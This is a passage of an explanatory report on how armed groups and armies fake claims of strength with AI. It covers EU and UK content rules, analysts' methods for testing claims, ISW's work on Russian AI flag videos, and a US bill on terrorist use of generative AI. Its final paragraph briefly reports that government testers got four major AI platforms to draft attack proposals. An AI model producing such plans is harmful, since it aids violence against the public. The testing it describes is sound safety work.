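Authorities use formal removal orders sparingly. The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026) summarises a European Commission evaluation published in late November. EU countries issued more than 3,400 orders between July 2023 and October 2026, about 85 a month. They also sent platforms almost 190,000 referrals, which ask a company to review content under its own rules. Up to April 2025, platforms took the content down after 92 per cent of orders. Use of the law varies widely between countries. Germany issued 245 orders in 2025 and the Irish police issued one, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal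 order under EU terrorist content regulation*.

The transparency rules in the EU's AI Act apply to AI-generated content whatever its subject. Under Article 50, companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable marks in its output, and those who use it to make deepfakes must disclose this, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

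In June the Commission published a voluntary code on how companies can comply. It combines several kinds of mark, starting with digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* reports that about 190 organisations had signed by 31 July, but Indicator counted only 82 signatories to the part about marking and detection. National authorities can still investigate signatories, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaking its transparency rules.

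The duties fall mainly on companies that have reason to comply, and much less on forgers and platforms. According to the law firm William Fry, someone who only passes on other people's AI content is not a "deployer", the Act's term for those who must disclose deepfakes. The Commission only encourages such intermediaries to preserve existing marks. The Act also exempts purely personal use, which a supporter who makes fakes at home might try to rely on. Members of an armed group are unlikely to label their forgeries in any case.

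The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 gives platforms a continuing duty instead of a one-hour deadline. Since March 2025 they have had to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep terrorist content away from users, and remove it swiftly once they know about it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act also made it an offence to knowingly send a false message with intent to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to its likely audience. Someone in Britain who faked a picture of an attack to terrify people might be guilty of this, but British police could do little about an anonymous account in another country.

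Reporting content should become easier in the EU under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that Meta has four months to let Facebook and Instagram users reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of the current 11 to 20. Users will also be able to explain why they are challenging a removal and attach evidence. The form may not help much with bluffs, because a false picture is often legal.

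### The cost of removing too much

Fast removal rules push companies to delete content when in doubt. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 62 officials, company staff and other experts about the terrorist content regulation. Its report, *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), found that moderation can fall disproportionately on Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often receives less scrutiny. The interviewees were not a representative sample, so the findings are better evidence of how mistakes happen than of how often they happen.

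A platform cannot contest an order before carrying it out and risks a penalty if it refuses. FRA found that smaller companies in particular are likely to defer to the authorities. After two orders within a year, an authority can also classify a company as exposed to terrorist content and require it to take further measures, which gives companies a reason to delete borderline posts beforehand. Some experts said the mere prospect of an order leads companies to act on voluntary referrals without properly assessing them. Referrals outnumber orders by more than 50 to one and lack the legal safeguards that come with orders.

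Germany's figures suggest that the orders can be wrong. In 2025 people objected to six of the 245 orders, and all six objections succeeded. That is only 2.4 per cent of the orders, but nobody challenged the others. Someone whose video is removed may not know how to object, or may not want to attract police attention.

Removal can also destroy evidence of war crimes, because fighters sometimes film themselves committing them. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, that relied on videos of killings posted on social media. A moderator applying a ban on violent groups could reasonably have deleted them all. If a platform deletes such videos before investigators copy them, the victims may lose the best record of what happened. Analysts also lose real footage that could show how many men and weapons a group has.

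The EU regulation partly allows for this by requiring companies to keep removed terrorist content for six months, so that courts and investigators can ask for it. But war crimes investigations often begin years later, and the rule does not protect content that a company deletes under its own policies. Platforms could give vetted archives access to removed footage for longer, although the archives would have to protect the people who appear in it. Labelling a picture that might be fake, or slowing its recommendation, avoids the problem because the platform can reverse either step if the picture proves to be real.

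## How analysts and officials can judge and answer claims of strength

Intelligence agencies and conflict researchers try to estimate a group's strength from evidence that the group did not choose to publish. Officials then have to decide which of the group's claims to answer, and how quickly. Even if analysts can disprove a fake in an afternoon, it may frighten people into staying off a city's streets before they do.

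### Estimating strength without the group's own media

Analysts often start with attacks that someone other than the group can confirm, such as a hospital, a reporter or the army that lost the soldiers. The number and locations of these attacks show how often and how far the group can strike. Totals that include other events can mislead. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Sahel Convoy Security* (Milnes, 2025) used nearly 3,000 records of JNIM's activities over twelve months from ACLED, a project that tracks political violence. The records include propaganda releases and the government's countermeasures, so anyone who counted them all as attacks would think JNIM much more active than it was.

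Territory can also understate a group's strength. Milnes describes how JNIM turned to blocking fuel deliveries in 2025, which put pressure on Mali's capital, Bamako, without JNIM having to hold territory. The resulting shortage was evidence of strength that would not have appeared on a map of captured towns.

Analysts geolocate footage by matching its buildings, roads and trees with satellite images. To date it, they look at shadows, weather, crops and damage, and search for older copies. A video can come from the claimed place but be older than claimed. In September 2026 the Russian Defence Ministry released 2025 footage from villages that Ukraine had just retaken and presented it as current, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia publishes old videos to deny Ukrainian liberation of frontline settlements* (2026).

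NASA also publishes satellite detections of heat from around the world, usually within about three hours. The satellites pass over a given place only a few times a day, cloud can block their view, and a hot spot does not show who started the fire. But the absence of a hot spot can help an analyst judge a claim. Suppose an analyst gives the picture of Puerto Vallarta in flames an even chance of being true. If satellites would miss a burning city 10 per cent of the time, and would detect nothing 70 per cent of the time when only scattered vehicles had burned, the analyst should lower the estimate from 50 to about 13 per cent when no hot spots appear.

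Some of the best evidence comes from inside the group. Intercepted calls can show who is giving orders, which is why a Colombian officer thought the army should have listened for them before announcing Marlon's death. Defectors know their own unit but often little about the rest of the group, and they may say what interrogators want to hear. Captured records are valuable because a group keeps them for its own use. In 2016 the Combating Terrorism Center analysed more than 4,600 leaked registration forms that the Islamic State had filled in for foreign recruits. Most dated from 2013 and 2014, so they were a poor guide to the group's numbers in 2016.

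Analysts can use financial records to work out the most fighters a group could be paying. A group that has $1 million a month for wages and pays each fighter $200 a month can pay at most 5,000. It may also have unpaid volunteers and men it has forced to fight.

Estimates that draw on all these sources can still be badly wrong. In September 2014 the CIA said that the Islamic State could muster between 20,000 and 31,500 fighters in Iraq and Syria, up from an earlier estimate of about 10,000. A spokesman attributed the rise to stronger recruitment since the group's victories that June, more activity on the battlefield and additional intelligence. The agency did not say how much of the increase came from new recruits and how much from counting fighters it had previously missed.

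Other figures were also hard to reconcile. In November 2014, when Kurdish leaders wanted heavier weapons from the West, a senior Kurdish official told The Independent that the Islamic State had at least 200,000 fighters. In August 2016 the American general commanding the campaign said it had taken about 45,000 enemy fighters off the battlefield, far more than the CIA's maximum for the whole force. Either the group had replaced its dead on a huge scale or at least one of the figures was wrong. Such counts are difficult partly because analysts must decide whether to include policemen, part-time guards and cooks who carry rifles.

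### One video, ten reposts

Analysts can use Bayes' rule to combine a group's own footage with outside evidence. Suppose again that 20 per cent of groups are strong, so the odds that a given group is strong are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The analyst multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio of each independent piece of evidence, then converts the result to a probability by dividing it by itself plus one.

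| Evidence | Odds that the group is strong | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 20% |
| A video with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 | 27% |
| Independent evidence with a ratio of 10 | 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 | 71% |
| The video and the independent evidence | 0.25 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.75 | 79% |
| Ten reposts of the video, counted as ten sources | 0.25 × 1.5¹⁰ = 14.4 | 94% |

The independent evidence might be hospital records and satellite images showing that the group overran a garrison. If an analyst already has these, the video raises the estimate by only eight percentage points. Ten reposts are no more evidence than the original video, as with the copies of Azzghim's videos in Mali, so the correct estimate is still 27 per cent. An analyst who counts each repost as separate evidence reaches 94 per cent and is more confident than one who has the hospital records.

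Analysts can easily recognise copies when ten accounts post the same clip, but it is harder to notice when several reports share a source. Three newspapers may quote the same army spokesman, and two intelligence agencies may have paid the same informant. Analysts can avoid double counting by tracing each report back to the person or instrument that first observed the event.

In the war in Ukraine, for example, Vladimir Putin said on 1 October 2026 that Russian forces had captured 1,301 square kilometres in September. UNITED24 Media's *Five-Meter-Tall Russians Go to War* compares his figure with two others. Slivochny Kapriz, a Russian mapping project, estimated that Russian-held territory had grown by 177.1 square kilometres. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research organisation in Washington that maps the fighting, calculated that Russian forces had captured 175.54 square kilometres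 but lost 256.35.

UNITED24 Media is a state-backed Ukrainian outlet, so it had reason to choose figures that embarrass Putin. The Russian project's estimate is still strong evidence against his claim, because a pro-Russian source would be more likely to overstate Russian gains than understate them. The close match between the two counts of captured land is weaker confirmation than it looks, because ISW's reports cite geolocations from the Slivochny Kapriz Telegram channel.

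### How ISW handles AI-made flag videos

ISW studies a state army, but the claims it tests resemble an insurgent group's claim to have taken a town. Small parties of Russian soldiers had long slipped past Ukrainian positions to unfurl a flag in front of a drone, then fled or, more often, died. In June 2026, Russian sources began circulating flag videos in which AI had added the soldiers or altered the scene. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026), an ISW study, identified at least 35 suspected videos between 1 June and 30 August. Commercial detection software flagged at least ten with high confidence, and ISW thinks the true number of fakes is probably higher.

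Geolocation alone cannot establish that these videos are genuine, because a match with a satellite image shows which place a video depicts, not whether the soldiers in it were ever there. Bern says that the makers include recognisable features of real places to make the footage look legitimate. The picture of Puerto Vallarta would also have matched, because its streets and church were real.

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) compares each video with other evidence of where the troops are. In mid-August Russian sources published footage of soldiers raising a flag in the village of Oskil. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 15, 2026* (2026) judged the footage likely to be AI-altered and reported no evidence of Russian troops within 17 kilometres of the village. Bern warns that suspected fakes increasingly get past detection software, so the distance is the more durable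 argument. It holds however realistic the video looks.

Visual flaws still help analysts identify AI-generated videos when they consider innocent explanations for the flaws. In a video of a soldier waving a flag in the town of Dobropillya, the flag suddenly appears attached to its pole by the opposite edge. Ruslan Leviev, who heads the open-source investigation group Conflict Intelligence Team, said that neither video compression nor a faulty camera sensor could explain this, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026).

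ISW gives more weight to footage that shows something its publisher had no reason to reveal. It credited Ukraine with an advance at Ozerne because footage showed Russian forces shelling a Ukrainian position there, although Russian sources had claimed to hold ground farther west. It also noted that a blogger close to the Kremlin contradicted the Russian Defence Ministry's claim to have entered Dobropillya. It treats footage of a soldier on an infiltration mission as evidence that he reached that place, but not that his army controls it.

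The Institute for the Study of War does not dismiss all evidence that favours Russia. Its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 5, 2025* (2025) accepted footage of Russian advances around the town of Myrnohrad, but called it "not yet dispositive" evidence that the Ukrainian troops there were surrounded.

ISW's wording changes with the evidence. In June 2026 it said that flag videos from the Kostyantynivka area may have been AI-generated, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Turns to AI Videos to Fake Battlefield Success Near Kostiantynivka*. By August it was calling particular clips likely fakes. Bern separates "suspected" videos from "assessed" ones. ISW lists its sources and says it uses no classified material, so a reader can repeat much of the work.

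Analysts could use the same questions to test a cartel video of gunmen in a village. They would ask whether the place matches the claim, whether the recording is recent, why else armed men might be there, and whether a visit amounts to control. The main difficulty would be finding enough other evidence. Drones from both armies constantly film the front in Ukraine, so a lack of any sign of soldiers near Oskil is evidence that none are there. In northern Mali, a lack of footage from a village may mean only that nobody there has a working phone.

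### When a fake is a sign of weakness

A group that fakes a victory probably could not film a real one. Sources in Ukraine's military command told the BBC that the Russian army still relied mainly on infiltration and turned to AI when it could not get even a small party into a village (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains*, 2026). Bern links fakes to poorly performing units, including formations from an army that a Ukrainian commander described as short of men. These accounts come from Russia's enemy, but Russian pro-war bloggers have also mocked units for the fakes.

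The videos may reflect weakness in individual units rather than in the whole army. Daniel Mealie, who leads ISW's geospatial team, thinks that units make them on their own initiative, although the Defence Ministry has reposted some. People familiar with the Kremlin told the Financial Times that Putin's demand for breakthroughs encourages commanders to invent them. Each officer passes the invented claim to a superior, who then plans the next attack from ground the army does not hold.

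Some false claims of strength are aimed first at the group's own leaders. On 5 December 2026 the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) discussed a report that the Russian command had removed a regiment's commander over AI-manipulated videos of advances that never happened. ISW said it was unclear whether the dismissal, if the report was true, was part of a wider effort to stop false reporting. An insurgent commander who depends on distant leaders for money and promotion has a similar reason to invent attacks, which could lead those leaders to overestimate their own movement's strength.

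Analysts can draw the wrong conclusion from a fake if they do not know who made it. Suppose that 30 per cent of weak groups fake a victory but only 10 per cent of strong ones do, and an analyst starts with a 20 per cent estimate that a particular group is strong. If the group's official media arm releases a fake, the analyst should lower that estimate to 8 per cent. Now suppose that 40 per cent of groups, whether strong or weak, also have fakes posted about them by strangers. An analyst who knows only that somebody has posted a fake should lower the estimate only to 17 per cent.

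Inferring weakness from a fake also fails when faking is routine. If strong and weak groups are equally likely to use AI, a fake is not evidence of either strength or weakness. JNIM advertised real attacks with AI-generated posters soon after helping to kill Mali's defence minister, so it would have been wrong to read the posters as a sign of decline. In Mexico, the Jalisco cartel killed 25 guardsmen the day the fake airliner circulated. A false claim can also come true later, because an army that fakes the capture of a village may take it the following month. Bern reports that most, but not all, of the settlements in the suspected videos were still under Ukrainian control at the end of August.

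### Mexico's answers in February 2026

Officials who rebut a false claim in the first hours usually have less evidence than ISW has after a day. In Mexico, the airport's operator, Grupo Aeroportuario del Pacífico, was among the first to respond to the rumours that followed El Mencho's death.

| Who responded | When | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Airport operator | Sunday 22 February, about 11:30 am | Videos did not show shootings at the airport, which was operating under military protection |
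| Jalisco government | Sunday | Various images were false |
| Security minister | Monday | The authorities would investigate accounts that had shared fake news |
| Mexican embassy in the United States | By Wednesday morning | No plane had caught fire, and the image appeared to be AI-generated |
| The Canadian Press | Wednesday, 9:29 am | Explained how it had checked two images and a video |
| Federal government | Wednesday's press conference | Showed a five-minute video listing false claims |

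The operator denied the shootings about two and a half hours after the burning began, early enough to influence what people did that day. The federal government showed its video two days after the roads were clear, too late to prevent panic on Sunday, though the video could still help people distrust the same accounts next time.

These denials came from fewer independent sources than their number suggests. The embassy had shared a post from InfodemiaMx, which CFJC Today's *Fact File* (2026) calls a fact-checking outlet. InfodemiaMx is a federal government initiative, and its head also introduced Wednesday's video, according to Mexico News Daily. A reader who saw the embassy, InfodemiaMx and the president's press conference all reject the story of the burning airliner had therefore heard from only one government. The operator had its own staff at the airport, so its denial was separate evidence.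 The Canadian Press offered better evidence than a denial, because anyone could put the picture of Puerto Vallarta into Google Lens and see the result themselves.

Some denials claimed too much. The airport's operator said the violence had not affected operations and there had been no incidents, but airlines had cancelled or diverted flights and frightened passengers had run through the terminal. A traveller stranded there had good reason to doubt the rest of the statement. Wednesday's video also denied that the United States had been involved in the operation, although American intelligence had helped to find Oseguera. Critics could cite that help to accuse the government of lying.

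Officials could have said in one statement what was true and what was false. "Vehicles are burning on the road outside, some flights are cancelled, and no aircraft is on fire" would have matched what people could see.

### What research says about warnings and corrections

Corrections generally work. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking*, tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom and found that they reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. However, participants read the corrections because they were in a study, and in Guadalajara the people who most needed a correction may have been in a chat group where nobody posted one.

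A correction after a false claim may do more for lasting beliefs than a warning before it. In *Timing Matters When Correcting Fake News*, Brashier and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 people true and false headlines and labelled each one as true or false before, during or after reading. A week later, labels shown afterwards had cut mistakes by 25.3 per cent, compared with 8.6 per cent for labels shown during reading and 5.7 per cent for labels shown beforehand. But the experiment measured beliefs a week later, and people hiding because of a false report of gunmen need the information at once.

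General warnings teach people to recognise manipulation before they meet it. *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience Against Misinformation on Social Media* (Roozenbeek et al., 2022) reports that YouTube users who watched short videos about common tricks, such as emotional language, became about 5 per cent better at recognising them. The gain is small, but the videos are cheap to show to millions of people.

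Warnings about AI can do harm. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two survey experiments in which warning people about deepfakes did not help them spot manipulated videos and made them more likely to disbelieve real ones. A government that keeps warning that cartel videos may be fake could leave people less willing to believe footage of a real roadblock, which would add to the liar's dividend.

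A warning about a specific lie avoids some of this. On 3 February 2022, three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, American officials said that Russia was planning to fake a video of an attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners, as a pretext for war. Reporters asked for evidence but did not get it, so the public had to take the government's word. A warning depends less on trust if it includes a way to check it. For example, an airport could tell people before a crisis where it posts its status, and they could compare it with public flight-tracking sites.

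Opponents can dismiss a video rebuttal as fake. After Russia claimed to have captured a town near Kupyansk, in north-eastern Ukraine, a Ukrainian officer posted videos of himself walking there, and Russian accounts called them AI-generated, according to RFE/RL's *'Not AI': Ukraine Fights To Debunk Russia's Battlefield Claims*. Footage of the same street from several independent news organisations would be harder to dismiss, because a sceptic would have to believe that they had all forged matching scenes.

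Officials also have to decide whether to answer a fake at all. Few of the false Mexican posts became very popular, and a president who publicly rebuts the less popular ones may spread them to people who would never have seen them.

### Real attacks and places reporters cannot reach

Officials do the most damage when they deny or hide a real attack. In January 2016 al-Shabaab overran a Kenyan army base at El Adde in Somalia and claimed to have killed more than 100 soldiers. Kenya never published a full death toll. The following month Somalia's president said that about 180 to 200 Kenyan soldiers had died, so al-Shabaab may have understated the toll. Kenyans then had reason to check al-Shabaab's figures before their own army's. Officials who cannot yet give a number can say so, confirm that the attack took place and promise an update.

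People have the fewest ways to check claims of strength where fighting cuts off both roads and phones. *Digital Communication as a Weapon* (de Bruijn, 2025) describes Boni, a small town in central Mali that jihadists blockaded three times between 2021 and 2025, the last time for about 19 months. In 2023 the jihadists destroyed a phone company's mast, and the government then ordered an internet shutdown to try to disrupt their communications. The armed groups kept communicating through other channels, but civilians could not call or send messages for months, until some could pay for satellite internet from the summer of 2024.

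During such a shutdown, the people who know whether a group controls the town cannot tell anyone, while the group can still publish. The government's shutdown therefore made jihadist claims about Boni harder to disprove. Residents recorded what was happening to them and shared it later in WhatsApp groups. These records may help historians and courts, but they come too late to correct a rumour.

De Bruijn found that disinformation is an essential part of the Malian army's communications strategy. It has persuaded most people on public platforms that the army is strong, but users are more sceptical in private groups. Because the army exaggerates its own victories, it will have trouble convincing those users that JNIM is exaggerating.

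Where there are no reporters, analysts can still use satellite images, market prices, fuel deliveries and interviews with people who have left. But displaced people may describe a town as it was when they fled, and relatives in one chat group may all be repeating one person's account. In such cases a wide range is more honest than a single figure, even if officials would prefer the figure.

### The American bill

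Two versions of a US bill, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, would require the Department of Homeland Security to report on how terrorists use generative AI. The House version would require yearly assessments for five years, each analysing the previous year's incidents and made in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, according to PolicySoup's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025). Under the Senate version, the department would publish each assessment and brief congressional committees within 30 days, according to the Office of Senator Rick Scott's *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Track Terrorist Organizations* (2026). The same announcement mentions propaganda videos that fabricate events to influence potential recruits, so the assessments could cover false claims of strength. They could also cover Mexican cartels, since the US government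 designated the Jalisco cartel a foreign terrorist organisation in February 2025.

An annual report could give researchers a regular public record, though it would come too late to help anyone check a breaking claim, such as that an airport is on fire. It would be most useful if it counted material from groups' official media arms, supporters' work and anonymous fakes separately. Combining them in one total would repeat the mistake of counting reposts as sources, and could make terrorist groups look more technically capable than they are.

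Neither version has become law. LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) records that a House committee approved the House version 21–0 in September 2025 and the full House passed it by voice vote on 19 November. The next day it went to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026) shows that the Senate version, introduced on 11 June 2026, went to the same committee. Both bills were still there in September 2026.

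The committee's incoming chair is preparing hearings on AI after government investigators got the four most-used AI platforms to draft proposals for an attack, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. Both bills will lapse if Congress passes neither before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.
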